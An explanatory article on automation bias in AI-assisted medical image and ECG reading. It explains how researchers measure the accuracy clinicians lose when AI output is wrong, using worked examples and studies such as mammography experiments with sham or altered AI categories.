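# How Wrong AI Output Lowers Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy

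## Reading medical images and ECGs with AI: tasks, outputs and kinds of error

Clinicians increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help interpret medical images and heart tracings (electrocardiograms, or ECGs). The software analyses the same mammogram, chest radiograph, skin photograph or ECG as the clinician and displays a result. The clinician remains responsible for the diagnosis and must decide how to use that result. Researchers have found in experiments that when the result is wrong, clinicians often make mistakes they would not have made alone. These researchers call the clinician a reader, whether that person is a radiologist, a dermatologist, a family doctor examining a mole or an emergency physician interpreting an ECG. Reading is aided when the clinician can see the AI output and unaided when they cannot.

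AI output differs from what most medical instruments provide. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion* that a laboratory analyser or heart monitor supplies data for the clinician to interpret, whereas AI systems supply interpretations, suggested diagnoses and estimates of risk. A potassium level helps a clinician reach a diagnosis, but "probably malignant" is already a diagnosis, or close to one, of the kind the reader was about to make.

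### What the reader decides

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. In screening, the women have no symptoms and very few have cancer, and the reader decides whether to recall each woman for further tests or return her to routine screening. European guidelines recommend that two readers assess each screening mammogram (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). For a finer judgement, many readers use the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 means a normal image, 2 a benign finding, 3 a probably benign one, 4 a suspicious one and 5 a finding highly suggestive of cancer. Category 0 means that the reader needs more images, and 6 applies to a cancer that a biopsy has already proved. Confusing a 1 with a 2 changes nothing for the patient, but moving from 3 to 4 usually replaces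 a repeat examination some months later with a biopsy.

Reading a chest radiograph is a more open task. The reader looks for any of a long list of findings, including a nodule that could be lung cancer, the shadowing of pneumonia, fluid around a lung, or air that has escaped into the chest and collapsed a lung. The ribs, heart and blood vessels overlap on the image and can hide any of these. Depending on the findings, the follow-up may be a CT scan, antibiotics, a chest drain or no further action. A reader can get one finding right and miss another on the same image.

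Clinicians assessing a skin lesion judge whether it is benign or malignant and, in practice, whether it should be removed. They work from a photograph or through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. Melanoma is the diagnosis they most fear missing. A pathologist normally makes the final diagnosis by examining the removed tissue.

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, usually from twelve viewpoints, called leads. One task is to identify the rhythm, such as atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers quiver irregularly and the risk of stroke rises. The other is to spot ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, which can raise or lower the ST segment, the stretch of the tracing after each main spike. Some of these shifts suggest a blocked artery that a cardiologist should open urgently, so the reader may have only minutes to interpret the ECG.

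These tasks require different amounts of searching and judging. Conti and colleagues make a related distinction between visual-perception errors, in which a radiologist fails to detect an abnormality, and cognitive errors, in which the radiologist sees it but misinterprets it. Both errors happen easily on a mammogram or chest film. In a close-up of a mole, the lesion fills the picture, so nearly all the difficulty is in judging it. The balance between searching and judging affects how a wrong AI output can mislead the reader.

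### What the software shows

The prompt, a mark that detection software places on a suspicious region, is one of the older forms of output. Computer-aided detection (CAD) reached mammography clinics in the late 1990s. Early CAD programs found candidate spots, scored each one on properties that engineers had chosen in advance, such as brightness, shape and texture, and marked those whose score passed a threshold. Newer systems use deep learning, in which a neural network learns the useful properties from large numbers of labelled images. The term CAD mostly refers to the older programs. The software can mark normal tissue or leave a cancer unmarked. Lowering the threshold makes it mark more faint cancers but also more normal tissue.

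US device regulation has separate rules for detection software, which directs a clinician's attention to parts of an image, and diagnostic software, which helps to characterise a lesion. Innolitics' *MYN · Analyzer, Medical Image* gives the text of the first rule, and the second is the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*. Some products do both.

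Software that characterises findings may display a category, such as a BI-RADS grade, "malignant" or "pneumonia". A wrong category matters most when the error crosses a threshold at which treatment changes, such as the one between BI-RADS 3 and 4. The category also doesn't show how close the call was, so a lesion that only just scored as benign gets the same label as an obviously harmless one.

A probability or risk score restores that information, but the reader has to know the scale. Conti and colleagues describe a mammography system that rates each examination from 1 to 10. In the screening trial that used it, scores of 1 to 7 counted as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate, and 10 as high. A reader who took a 7 for a 70% chance of cancer would badly misunderstand it. A number can mislead because it is wrong about the patient, because it is poorly calibrated (if, say, only 5% of the lesions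 with a displayed risk of 30% turn out to be cancer), or because the reader misunderstands what it means.

A heatmap colours the areas of an image that the software flags as suspicious or that most influenced its result. It can highlight the wrong place. A more awkward problem occurs when it highlights the right place but the diagnosis is wrong, because highlighting a real lesion may make a false "benign" result look well founded.

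ECG machines commonly print a statement on the tracing, such as "atrial fibrillation" or "normal ECG". The statement may name the wrong rhythm, indicate a heart attack that is not happening or omit one that is. It usually comes without a probability, and it is often already printed before the reader first examines the tracing.

The newest form of output is written reasoning, in which a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, can describe an image and argue for a diagnosis. This output can fail in more ways, because the description, the argument and the conclusion can each be wrong separately. For example, a model may describe a lesion's border as irregular when it is smooth. The reader can catch this error by checking the description against the image.

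### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose that 1,000 women attend screening and 10 of them have breast cancer. A reader recalls 107 women, as follows.

| | Recalled | Not recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 women with cancer | 8 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) |
| 990 women without cancer | 99 (false positives) | 891 (true negatives) |

A false positive occurs when the reader reports a disease that the person doesn't have, and a false negative occurs when the reader misses a disease that the person has. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader identifies, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader reports as not having it, here 891 of 990, or 90%.

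Both figures are necessary because the percentage of correct answers can be misleading. A reader who recalled none of the 1,000 women would be right about 990 of them, or 99%, but would find no cancers. The two figures also trade off, since a reader who recalls women on slighter suspicion gains sensitivity but loses specificity.

By the same arithmetic, an AI system with the figures in the table would be wrong about 101 women. For 99 of them, the error could lead to an unnecessary recall, with its worry and extra tests, and for the other 2 it could lead to a missed cancer. False alarms therefore far outnumber misses in screening, although a single miss can do much more harm.

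### Where the ideas came from

The terms for how wrong output affects people come from aviation and process control. In the late 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people behave when an automated aid fails. They and their colleagues had airline pilots fly scenarios in which the cockpit automation created opportunities for error. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes a simpler task for students, who kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses, but out of 100 events it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Participants knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always right. In process control, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* distinguished a plant operator's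 complacency towards an alarm from complacency towards the automated diagnosis of the fault. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) later reviewed research on complacency and automation bias together and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on incorrect AI output, and an error of omission is missing a finding because the AI did not flag it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, makes the same distinction, describing commission as following incorrect advice and omission as failing to act because there was no prompt.

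A reader makes an error of commission by acting on wrong AI output. For example, a screening mammogram may show a faint density in the left breast on one view but not the other, as happens when layers of normal tissue overlap. The reader would ordinarily pass the examination as normal, but the software has marked the density and given the examination its highest risk score. The reader recalls the woman, and further images show nothing abnormal.

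Conti and colleagues illustrate omission with an imagined case from a busy screening session. The software marks suspicious lesions with a heatmap, but on one examination it marks nothing. The radiologist signs the report as negative without looking closely and misses a small mass with spiky edges, a typical sign of cancer.

An error of omission, in which the reader misses a disease because the software gave no prompt, is always a false negative. An error of commission, in which the reader acts on a wrong output, can be a false positive or a false negative. For example, a reader who accepts the software's "benign" label on a melanoma commits an error of commission and misses a cancer. Some misses fit both categories. If the software leaves a mammogram with a cancer unmarked and gives it a low risk score of 2, the reader gets no prompt and is also falsely reassured, so a miss could be called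 either omission or commission.

The definition of omission also requires that the reader miss the finding because the software did not mark it. An unmarked cancer may be so faint that the same reader would have overlooked it without the software. Attributing the miss to the output therefore depends on knowing roughly what the reader would have done alone.

### Complacency and anchoring

A complacent reader examines an image more briefly or narrowly than the software's error rate warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey associate complacency with conditions in which several tasks compete for attention. A radiologist with a long worklist and a ringing phone works in similar conditions. Complacency does not always lead to mistakes, because if the software is right about every image, the complacent reader will be too.

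Automation bias, by contrast, concerns the decision. Skitka's definition of a commission error includes people who follow the aid without verifying it and people who follow it despite contrary indications. The first kind of reader recalls the woman without examining the density on the second view, while the second kind sees the density disappear on that view and recalls her anyway. Complacency may explain the first reader's mistake but hardly the second's, and telling them to look more carefully would help only the first.

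Anchoring is adjusting too little from a first value, an idea that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made familiar in the 1970s. Suppose a reader working alone would put the chance that a breast lesion is malignant at 40%, but the software first displays 5%. The reader studies the image, finds the same worrying features, and raises the estimate only to 15%. This reader checked the image rather than simply deferring to the software, but started from too low a number. Anchoring can also happen without AI, for example when a radiologist relies on an old report. In another case that Conti and colleagues imagine, a radiologist sees a mass at the site of a known harmless cyst and takes it for the same cyst, although it has grown and changed.

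Anchoring and automation bias can be impossible to tell apart in a single case. Conti and colleagues also imagine a radiologist who worries about subtle spikes at the edge of a lesion but drops the worry after seeing a low malignancy score from the software. The radiologist reports the lesion as probably benign, and a biopsy later shows that it is an invasive cancer. They classify the case as anchoring, but it could equally be called automation bias, since the radiologist set aside a sound judgement in favour of an automated one.

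Moving towards the software's answer is not always a bias. If a system is right about a certain kind of lesion more often than the reader is, its output deserves weight, and a reader who gives it that weight will sometimes follow it into an error. Sánchez calls reliance calibrated when clinicians come to the software with their own ideas about the diagnosis, weigh its answer alongside everything else they know, and check the case again where the two conflict. Checking is the hardest step, because a radiologist who doubts the software can only go back to the image, which may itself be unclear, whereas Skitka's students could look at a gauge that was always right. For a related reason, Alberdi (2009), writing on human error with computer aids, warned against treating complacency as the natural explanation, because people who decide under uncertainty can go wrong with an aid through more complicated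 reasoning. A reader who accepts a wrong output may have looked hard at an ambiguous image and then deferred to a system that is usually right.

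## How the accuracy lost to wrong AI output is measured

To measure the harm from wrong output, researchers have to compare clinicians' readings with and without the AI. Many studies report this comparison as overall accuracy, which is a poor measure of harm because it averages a small improvement on many cases with a much larger decline on a few.

### Splitting cases by whether the AI was right

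In a hypothetical reader study, clinicians interpret 2,000 cases without AI and later interpret the same cases with an AI system that is wrong about 300 of them (15%).

| | AI right (1,700 cases) | AI wrong (300 cases) | All 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct unaided | 1,445 (85%) | 180 (60%) | 1,625 (81.25%) |
| Correct aided | 1,564 (92%) | 105 (35%) | 1,669 (83.45%) |

Overall accuracy rises by 2.2 percentage points, so the AI helps on balance. But that rise combines 119 extra correct answers where the AI was right with 75 fewer where it was wrong. The following quantities keep the two effects apart:

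- The gain on AI-correct cases, G, is aided minus unaided accuracy where the AI is right: 92 − 85 = 7 points.
- The conditional accuracy loss, L, is unaided minus aided accuracy where the AI is wrong: 60 − 35 = 25 points.
- The correct-wrong contrast is aided accuracy where the AI is right minus aided accuracy where it is wrong: 92 − 35 = 57 points.

The contrast is the easiest to obtain, since it needs no unaided reading, and it is also the easiest to misread. Of the 57 points, 7 are G and 25 are L. The other 25 existed before the readers saw any AI output, because unaided accuracy was already 85% on one set of cases and 60% on the other. (That this gap equals L is a coincidence of the example.)

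In real data the contrast and the loss can be much further apart. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 aided readings. The pathologists got 26 of those 120 right, or 22%, compared with about 93% where the AI was right, so the contrast was roughly 71 points. In 93 of the 120 readings the final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong output, but in 81 of those 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 had gone from right to wrong. The published counts don't determine L exactly, but they imply that the pathologists were right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so L was at most 13 in 120, or about 11 points.

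### The net effect and the break-even error share

Weighting G and L by how often each applies gives the net effect of the AI. If e is the share of cases on which the AI is wrong, then:

net effect = (1 − e) × G − e × L = 0.85 × 7 − 0.15 × 25 = +2.2 points

The AI stops helping when the two terms are equal:

(1 − e) × G = e × L, which gives e = G / (G + L) = 7 / 32, or about 22%

The hypothetical AI is wrong on 15% of cases, which is below this break-even share. If a hospital used it on patients unlike those in its training data and the error share rose to 25%, the same readers would be 1 percentage point less accurate with it than without it. This calculation assumes that G and L don't change as e rises. Readers who noticed the extra errors would probably rely on the AI less, which would reduce both G and L.

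The formula also counts every error equally, although a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy do different amounts of harm. If losing a correct answer did three times as much harm as gaining one did good, L would be multiplied by three and the break-even share would fall to 7 / (7 + 75), or just under 9%. A simpler remedy is to calculate G and L separately for patients with and without the disease, which shows whether the AI lowers the readers' sensitivity or specificity.

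### Counting overturned correct reads

L compares averages, so it doesn't show which answers changed. In the example, correct answers on the AI-wrong cases fell from 180 to 105. This could be because 75 correct answers became wrong and nothing else changed, or because 90 became wrong while 15 wrong answers became right after a second look helped. L is 25 points either way.

Published rates of overturned reads use different denominators, so they are not directly comparable. The 90 overturned reads are 50% of the 180 correct reads that a wrong output could have overturned, 30% of the AI-wrong cases and 4.5% of all aided readings. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses the widest denominator, all aided readings. In that study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and two weeks later with AI. Inaccurate AI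 estimates overturned accurate judgements in 38 of 560 aided estimates, or about 7%. Guo and colleagues' 12 overturned reads are only 0.2% of all their aided readings, mostly because the AI was seldom wrong. At most 38 of their correct unaided reads were paired with a wrong output, so the AI overturned at least 32% of such reads.

The narrow denominator shows most clearly how a wrong output affects a reader who was right. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) used it to test AI agents rather than clinicians. The paper defined the rate as the probability that the later answer is wrong, given that the earlier answer was right and the claim shown in between was false.

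The word "over-reliance" also has more than one definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses it whenever a person accepts incorrect advice, which would include all 93 matching diagnoses in the lung study. Only 12 of those would count under the definition in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which requires that the person was right at first and changed their answer. The 2025 paper also notes that reliance can't be inferred when the first answer and the advice agree. They agreed in the 81 readings that were wrong both times. Some of those pathologists might have corrected themselves on a second look if the AI had not confirmed their mistake, but a count of answers changed from right to wrong would leave those cases out.

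When the answer is a number, such as a risk of cancer, researchers can also measure how far the reader moved towards the AI's estimate. The weight of advice is the reader's final estimate minus their initial one, divided by the AI's estimate minus the reader's initial one. The anchored reader described earlier, who estimated 40% alone and 15% after seeing the AI's 5%, has a weight of (15 − 40) / (5 − 40), or 0.71. A weight of 0 means the reader ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI in which the mean weight was 0.54. The weight is undefined when the reader's initial estimate equals the AI's. It also measures influence rather than harm, since a high weight is good when the AI is right.

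### Sham output or real output

Experimenters who write the output themselves (sham AI) can choose which cases it gets wrong. They can also show the same radiograph with a correct diagnosis to half the readers and a wrong one to the rest. The two sets of cases are then equally difficult, so unaided accuracy is the same for both and the contrast equals G + L. Separating G from L still requires unaided readings of those cases, which Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment (2023) and Gaube and colleagues' chest radiograph experiment (2021) did not include.

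Real AI tends to make its errors on hard cases. A cancer that is faint or hidden behind dense tissue gives both software and clinicians little evidence. Software is also trained on labels, usually supplied by clinicians, that are least reliable for ambiguous images. In Guo and colleagues' lung study, unaided accuracy was at most 33% on the AI-wrong cases, compared with 83% overall. This limits the harm that can be measured, because readers cannot lose more correct answers than they had, so L cannot exceed unaided accuracy on the AI-wrong cases.

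Software can also fail on images that most specialists read correctly. These errors may be more dangerous, because readers have more accuracy to lose on such images. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested fracture software on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a disorder that makes bones brittle. On 86 occasions at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI, and in 76 of them the radiologists were right. This count leaves out errors that the radiologists and the software shared, so it can't show that most of the AI's errors were on easy images.

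Sham errors can therefore give a larger L than real ones if the experimenters put them on easy cases. They can also give a smaller L, because crude errors are easy to reject. A "highly suspicious" grade on a plainly normal breast may also make readers wary of the AI for the rest of the session.

The share of wrong outputs in a study also affects the overall accuracy it measures. A study of harm needs many wrong outputs, so its designers may make the AI wrong on 30% of cases when the real product is wrong on 5%. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of radiology detection software, accepts case sets with extra disease or extra difficulty but advises against selecting cases by how the device performed on them. That advice is sensible for a manufacturer trying to show a benefit. Researchers studying harm have good reason to depart from it, but the overall accuracy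 they measure then doesn't apply to the real product. Putting the study's G and L into the formula with the real product's error share gives a better estimate. This estimate is still imperfect, because readers who see an error every few cases may learn to distrust the AI more than readers who see one a week.

### The same readers or separate groups

The simplest design assigns some readers to work unaided and others to work with the AI. Nobody sees a case twice, so memory of a case can't affect the result. But one group may contain better readers, and with ten people in each, random assignment doesn't reliably even them out. The researchers also can't count how often readers changed their answers because of the AI, since no reader answers the same case both with and without it.

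Having the same readers interpret every case with and without AI removes the differences in skill. In a sequential design, the reader records a diagnosis, immediately sees the AI output and then confirms or changes the answer. Because the two answers are minutes apart, a change between them is probably related to the output. The FDA guidance notes that the aided answer benefits from extra time with the image, and that readers who know help is coming may put less effort into the unaided answer, which makes the AI look better than it is. It suggests withholding the AI output on a random fraction of cases and telling the reader only after the first answer is recorded. Sequential studies also don't show what happens when the output is on the screen from the start, as it often is in practice.

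In the first session of a crossover study, readers interpret half the cases unaided and the other half with AI. After a washout interval long enough for them to forget the images, they interpret all the cases again with the conditions swapped. Effects of the session itself, such as fatigue or growing familiarity with the task, then cancel out. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions. Rosbach and colleagues waited two weeks, and all their participants worked alone first and with AI second, so practice could account for some of the change.

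After a washout, readers may interpret the same case differently even without AI. Suppose the readers in the invented study interpreted the 300 AI-wrong cases again a month later, still without AI. On reflection or through a lapse, they might change 18 of their 180 correct answers to wrong ones and 18 of their 120 wrong answers to correct ones. Accuracy would be 60% both times, so these changes would not, on average, distort L. They would inflate the rate of overturned reads, however, because that rate counts only changes from correct to wrong. In this example, 10% of correct reads would be overturned without AI. If the rate with wrong AI output were 50%, the output would account for only about 40 percentage points.

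Guo and colleagues' data contain some of this re-reading noise. Of the 32 readings that were right without AI and wrong with it, only 12 involved adopting a wrong AI output. In at least 19 of the other 20, the pathologist changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one even though the AI showed the correct one. The 12 probably also include some changes that would have happened anyway.

A second unaided reading measures this noise directly. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* describes a study that included one, although its purpose was to compare two CAD settings. Six radiologists read each chest radiograph unaided and then with one setting. A month later, they read it unaided again and then with the other setting. The differences between the two unaided readings give an imperfect baseline for changes of mind,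 because the radiologists had already seen CAD marks on the same images before the second reading.

### Small numbers of wrong cases

L is harder to measure when the AI is more accurate, because there are fewer wrong outputs to test. A system that is right 94% of the time makes only about 12 errors in a set of 200 cases. If one reader gets 6 of those 12 right, the 95% confidence interval for that reader's accuracy runs from about 25% to 75%. Adding readers helps only partly, because they all interpret the same 12 cases. Suppose the average loss is 25 points but varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 30. Even with unlimited readers, the interval for L would run from about 6 to 44 points. With 48 wrong cases, it would shrink to about 16 to 34.

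A large number of readings can come from only a few cases. The 120 readings with wrong AI output in the lung study amount to 15 cases, each read by eight pathologists. Roy and colleagues had 13 to 18 eligible cases for each AI model they tested and reported intervals of roughly 20 points either way.

Mixed models are the usual way to take account of this. A mixed logistic model describes the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In its simplest form:

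log-odds of a correct answer = average + effect of AI + shift for this reader + shift for this case

The shifts account for differences in reader skill and case difficulty, so ten readers' answers on 12 cases don't count as 120 independent observations. This version of the model still assumes that AI changes the odds equally for every reader and every case. If some errors are much more persuasive than others, the model needs another term that lets the effect vary, or its intervals will be too narrow. Guo and colleagues used a different method, which grouped answers by each pairing of pathologist and case. It accounts for the correlation between one pathologist's two readings of a case, but not between eight pathologists' readings of it. Their interval for the overall benefit of AI, an odds ratio of 2.13 to 2.51, is therefore probably too narrow.

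*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues, 2020) was an early study to use a mixed model split by whether the AI was correct. In it, 11 pathologists classified 80 slides as one of two liver cancers, hepatocellular carcinoma or cholangiocarcinoma. Each pathologist read every slide with and without the AI software, at least two weeks apart. For the aided readings, the pathologist uploaded a patch of the slide, and the software returned a probability for each cancer and a heatmap. Because its output depended on the patch chosen, the software could be right for one pathologist and wrong for another on the same slide.

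Overall, accuracy rose from 89.8% without assistance to 91.4% with it, and the odds ratio of 1.28 was not statistically significant. Kiani and colleagues then fitted the same model separately to the 1,482 readings where the software was right and the 278 where it was wrong, counting aided and unaided readings together. Assistance multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 when the software was right and cut them to about a quarter when it was wrong (an odds ratio of 0.25, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.51). These two effects nearly cancelled out in the overall result. The software is long out of date, but *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a review from March 2026, calls the experiment one of the clearest demonstrations in liver pathology that AI can both help and harm.

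The loss in percentage points for a given odds ratio depends on the starting accuracy. A ratio of 0.25 would take a pathologist from 80% to 50% accuracy on one slide but from 95% to about 83% on an easier one. Kiani and colleagues also give percentages for the least differentiated tumours, where the pathologists' accuracy was 76% unaided and 31% with a wrong prediction. The 45-point difference is probably larger than the true L for this group, because the 76% covers all such tumours, while the 31% covers only those on which the software was wrong, and these were probably harder than average.

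### Who decides that the AI was wrong

All these measures depend on the reference standard, the diagnosis that the researchers treat as true. A biopsy provides a good reference standard for many cancers, but only some patients have a biopsy. For other conditions, a panel of experts often decides the diagnosis, and the FDA advises that panel members should not also be readers in the study.

A panel that sees the AI output while setting the reference standard can accept the same AI errors as the readers. Suppose a radiograph shows pneumonia, the AI reports none, and the panel agrees with the AI. Of ten readers, eight diagnose pneumonia without the AI and three do so with it, a true loss of 50 points. But the study counts "no pneumonia" as correct, so it records two readers right without the AI and seven right with it, a gain of 50 points. The errors most likely to persuade a panel are probably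 also the ones most likely to persuade readers, so the most harmful cases drop out of L and G is inflated.

In a related case, the AI has learned from the same collection of labels that researchers use to judge it. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély studied this in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), with 51 high-school students rather than clinicians. The students looked for osteoarthritis on 50 knee radiographs from a public repository, with and without AI, in a crossover with a 28-day washout. The repository's original labels were set without AI help, but the AI had trained on other images and labels from the same repository. The researchers scored the students' answers against the original labels and then against the consensus of a new panel of one radiologist and two trainees, who saw neither the labels nor the AI output.

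AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the repository's labels, a statistically significant gain. The panel judged 23 of the 50 images too borderline to call. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the effect was not significant in the main analysis. Most of the apparent benefit came from the borderline images, where the AI moved students towards the repository's label.

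The panel's labels also halved the measured harm. The students agreed with a wrong AI output in 15.6% of aided readings by the original labels and in 7.8% by the panel's. Excluding the borderline images lowered the figure to 11.4%, and relabelling five others accounted for the rest of the drop. As a share of the readings where the AI was wrong, agreement fell from 52% to 35%. On three of the five relabelled images, the AI had reported osteoarthritis and the panel agreed, so 101 readings that had counted as over-reliance became correct. On the other two, the AI had reported no osteoarthritis and the panel disagreed, so 51 readings that had counted as correct became over-reliance.

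The panel's grades were not necessarily more accurate than the repository's. Before their consensus meeting, the panel members agreed only slightly on the exact grade of arthritis, and they tended to grade more severely than the repository did. On the images where the two standards differed, the AI's output didn't match the repository's grade especially often, so the study doesn't show that the AI had inherited the repository's mistakes. Both standards are defensible, but the rate of over-reliance calculated from the same students' responses was twice as high under one as under the other.

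## Wrong categories suggested to mammogram readers

A radiologist who sees a suggested "BI-RADS 4" beside a mammogram can copy the category into the report without deciding whether the tissue looks like cancer. When the software only marks a place on the image, the radiologist still has to make that decision.

A category is also harder to check than a mark on the image. A mark on normal tissue often looks wrong as soon as the radiologist examines the spot. A category sums up the examination, so a radiologist who doubts it has to go over the images again and choose between neighbouring grades. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* points out that even trained radiologists interpret mammograms differently. A category that is off by one grade therefore rarely looks obviously wrong.

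### Twelve wrong suggestions among forty

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with a sham AI that suggested a category for each. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The experimenters made the suggestions wrong for 12 of the other 40. Pictures in AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023) show that the screen also offered a heatmap, which the radiologist could switch off.

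The table gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly. The experience figures count only time spent on mammography and come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Radiologists | Mean experience | Correct, right suggestion | Correct, wrong suggestion | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
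| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 5 | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists graded on average between two and three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and the very experienced ones between five and six. Across all 27 radiologists, accuracy averaged about 81% when the suggestions were right and 27% when they were wrong.

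Each pair compares accuracy with correct suggestions to accuracy with wrong ones. The pairs don't show how much accuracy the wrong suggestions took away, because the experiment had no unaided readings, as Diagnostic Imaging notes. People still often quote them as drops. Sánchez writes that accuracy "fell" from 79.7% to 19.8%, and Diagnostic Imaging describes a decrease of nearly 60 percent. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, states that accuracy "collapsed" although the images were identical. But each radiologist saw each mammogram with only one suggestion, right or wrong, so a radiologist's two percentages come from different mammograms. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, part of the difference would have existed without any AI.

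Difficulty is still very unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy. With wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, the same as random guessing among five categories. The suggestions caused no loss only if these radiologists would have done no better than guessing on those 12 mammograms when working alone. If they would have graded half of them correctly, the loss was about 30 percentage points, and if 65%, about 45. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a substantial loss, but it doesn't show which of these figures is closer to the truth.

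AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of mammogram readers that included unaided readings. Median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer.

The lack of unaided readings also makes the groups harder to compare. With right suggestions, all three groups were about 80% accurate. With wrong ones, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced, a gap of 26 points. Experience may help a radiologist reject bad advice. The very experienced radiologists may also have been better at grading throughout, with right suggestions hiding the difference by raising every group's accuracy. Both explanations are probably true to some extent. Unaided readings would have shown how much of the gap was due to ordinary skill.

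Dratsch and colleagues measured more directly how much the suggestions swayed each group by calculating a "degree of bias" for cases in which the AI suggested too high a category. It averaged 4.0 for the inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced, and the inexperienced group differed significantly from each of the others. The least experienced radiologists were therefore the most likely to follow the AI and grade a breast as more suspicious than it was, which would mean extra examinations and biopsies for some women. The number of extra biopsies can't be calculated from these scores, because it depends on where on the scale each rating shifted.

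The inexperienced radiologists had reasons to defer to the AI. They rated its accuracy a median of 9 out of 10 and their own grading skill a median of 2 out of 10, Diagnostic Imaging reports. The sham AI was right about 38 of the 50 mammograms, or 76%. A radiologist with five months of mammography experience might reasonably expect a system to be the better judge after it has been right ten times in a row. A commercial product would usually give its users a much longer run of correct answers.

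AuntMinnie classifies automation errors by their result, so any missed cancer counts as an omission, even if the radiologist copied a suggested category that was too low. The same miss can therefore have different names in different studies.

### Real output shifted by one category

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues altered part of an AI system's output. Six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read 200 mammography examinations three times between March and June 2024, with at least a month between sessions. They read them first unaided, then with the AI's category, and finally with the category and a heatmap.

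The researchers moved the AI's category by one step for 60 examinations (30%) without telling the radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* explains that they wanted a plausible error that wasn't obvious. The category appeared before the radiologist had made a decision in AI-first readings, and afterwards in AI-second readings, when the radiologist could still revise the answer. Six radiologists read the 60 altered examinations in each AI session, making 360 readings per session, half of them in each order.

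| Response to the altered category | Category alone | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first: followed it | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI-second: revised a correct answer towards it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two rows measure different things. The AI-first row overstates the harm because it includes readings in which the radiologist would have chosen the same wrong category alone, which must happen fairly often when the error is a single step. The AI-second row counts only correct first answers that radiologists changed to wrong ones after seeing the AI's suggestion, but it divides them by all 180 readings, including those in which the first answer was already wrong. The radiologists' unaided accuracy was 86.2% on the examinations that the researchers left unaltered. If their first answers were right equally often on the altered examinations, about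 155 of the 180 were correct, and the radiologists changed 61 of those, or 39%, after seeing the AI's suggestion.

AuntMinnieEurope suggests that a safer workflow may require radiologists to read the images unaided first and document their impression. The study's figures give this idea little support. Radiologists who had already given a correct answer abandoned it in 33.9% of readings, only four readings fewer than the number in which radiologists followed the AI from the start. Some of the AI-first errors would have happened anyway, so the AI may have done more harm in the AI-second readings. Recording the first answer could still be useful, because it shows a colleague or an auditor that the radiologist changed the answer.

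The two least experienced radiologists followed the altered category in 41.7% of AI-first readings and revised towards it in 38.3% of AI-second readings. The rates were 30.0% and 28.3% for the two most experienced, and the totals imply about 37% and 35% for the two with intermediate experience. The rates fell with experience, as expected, but each comes from two people and 60 readings. The AI-first gap between the most and least experienced is seven readings, which one unusually sceptical senior radiologist could account for. The pattern is more believable because the much larger group in Cologne also showed it.

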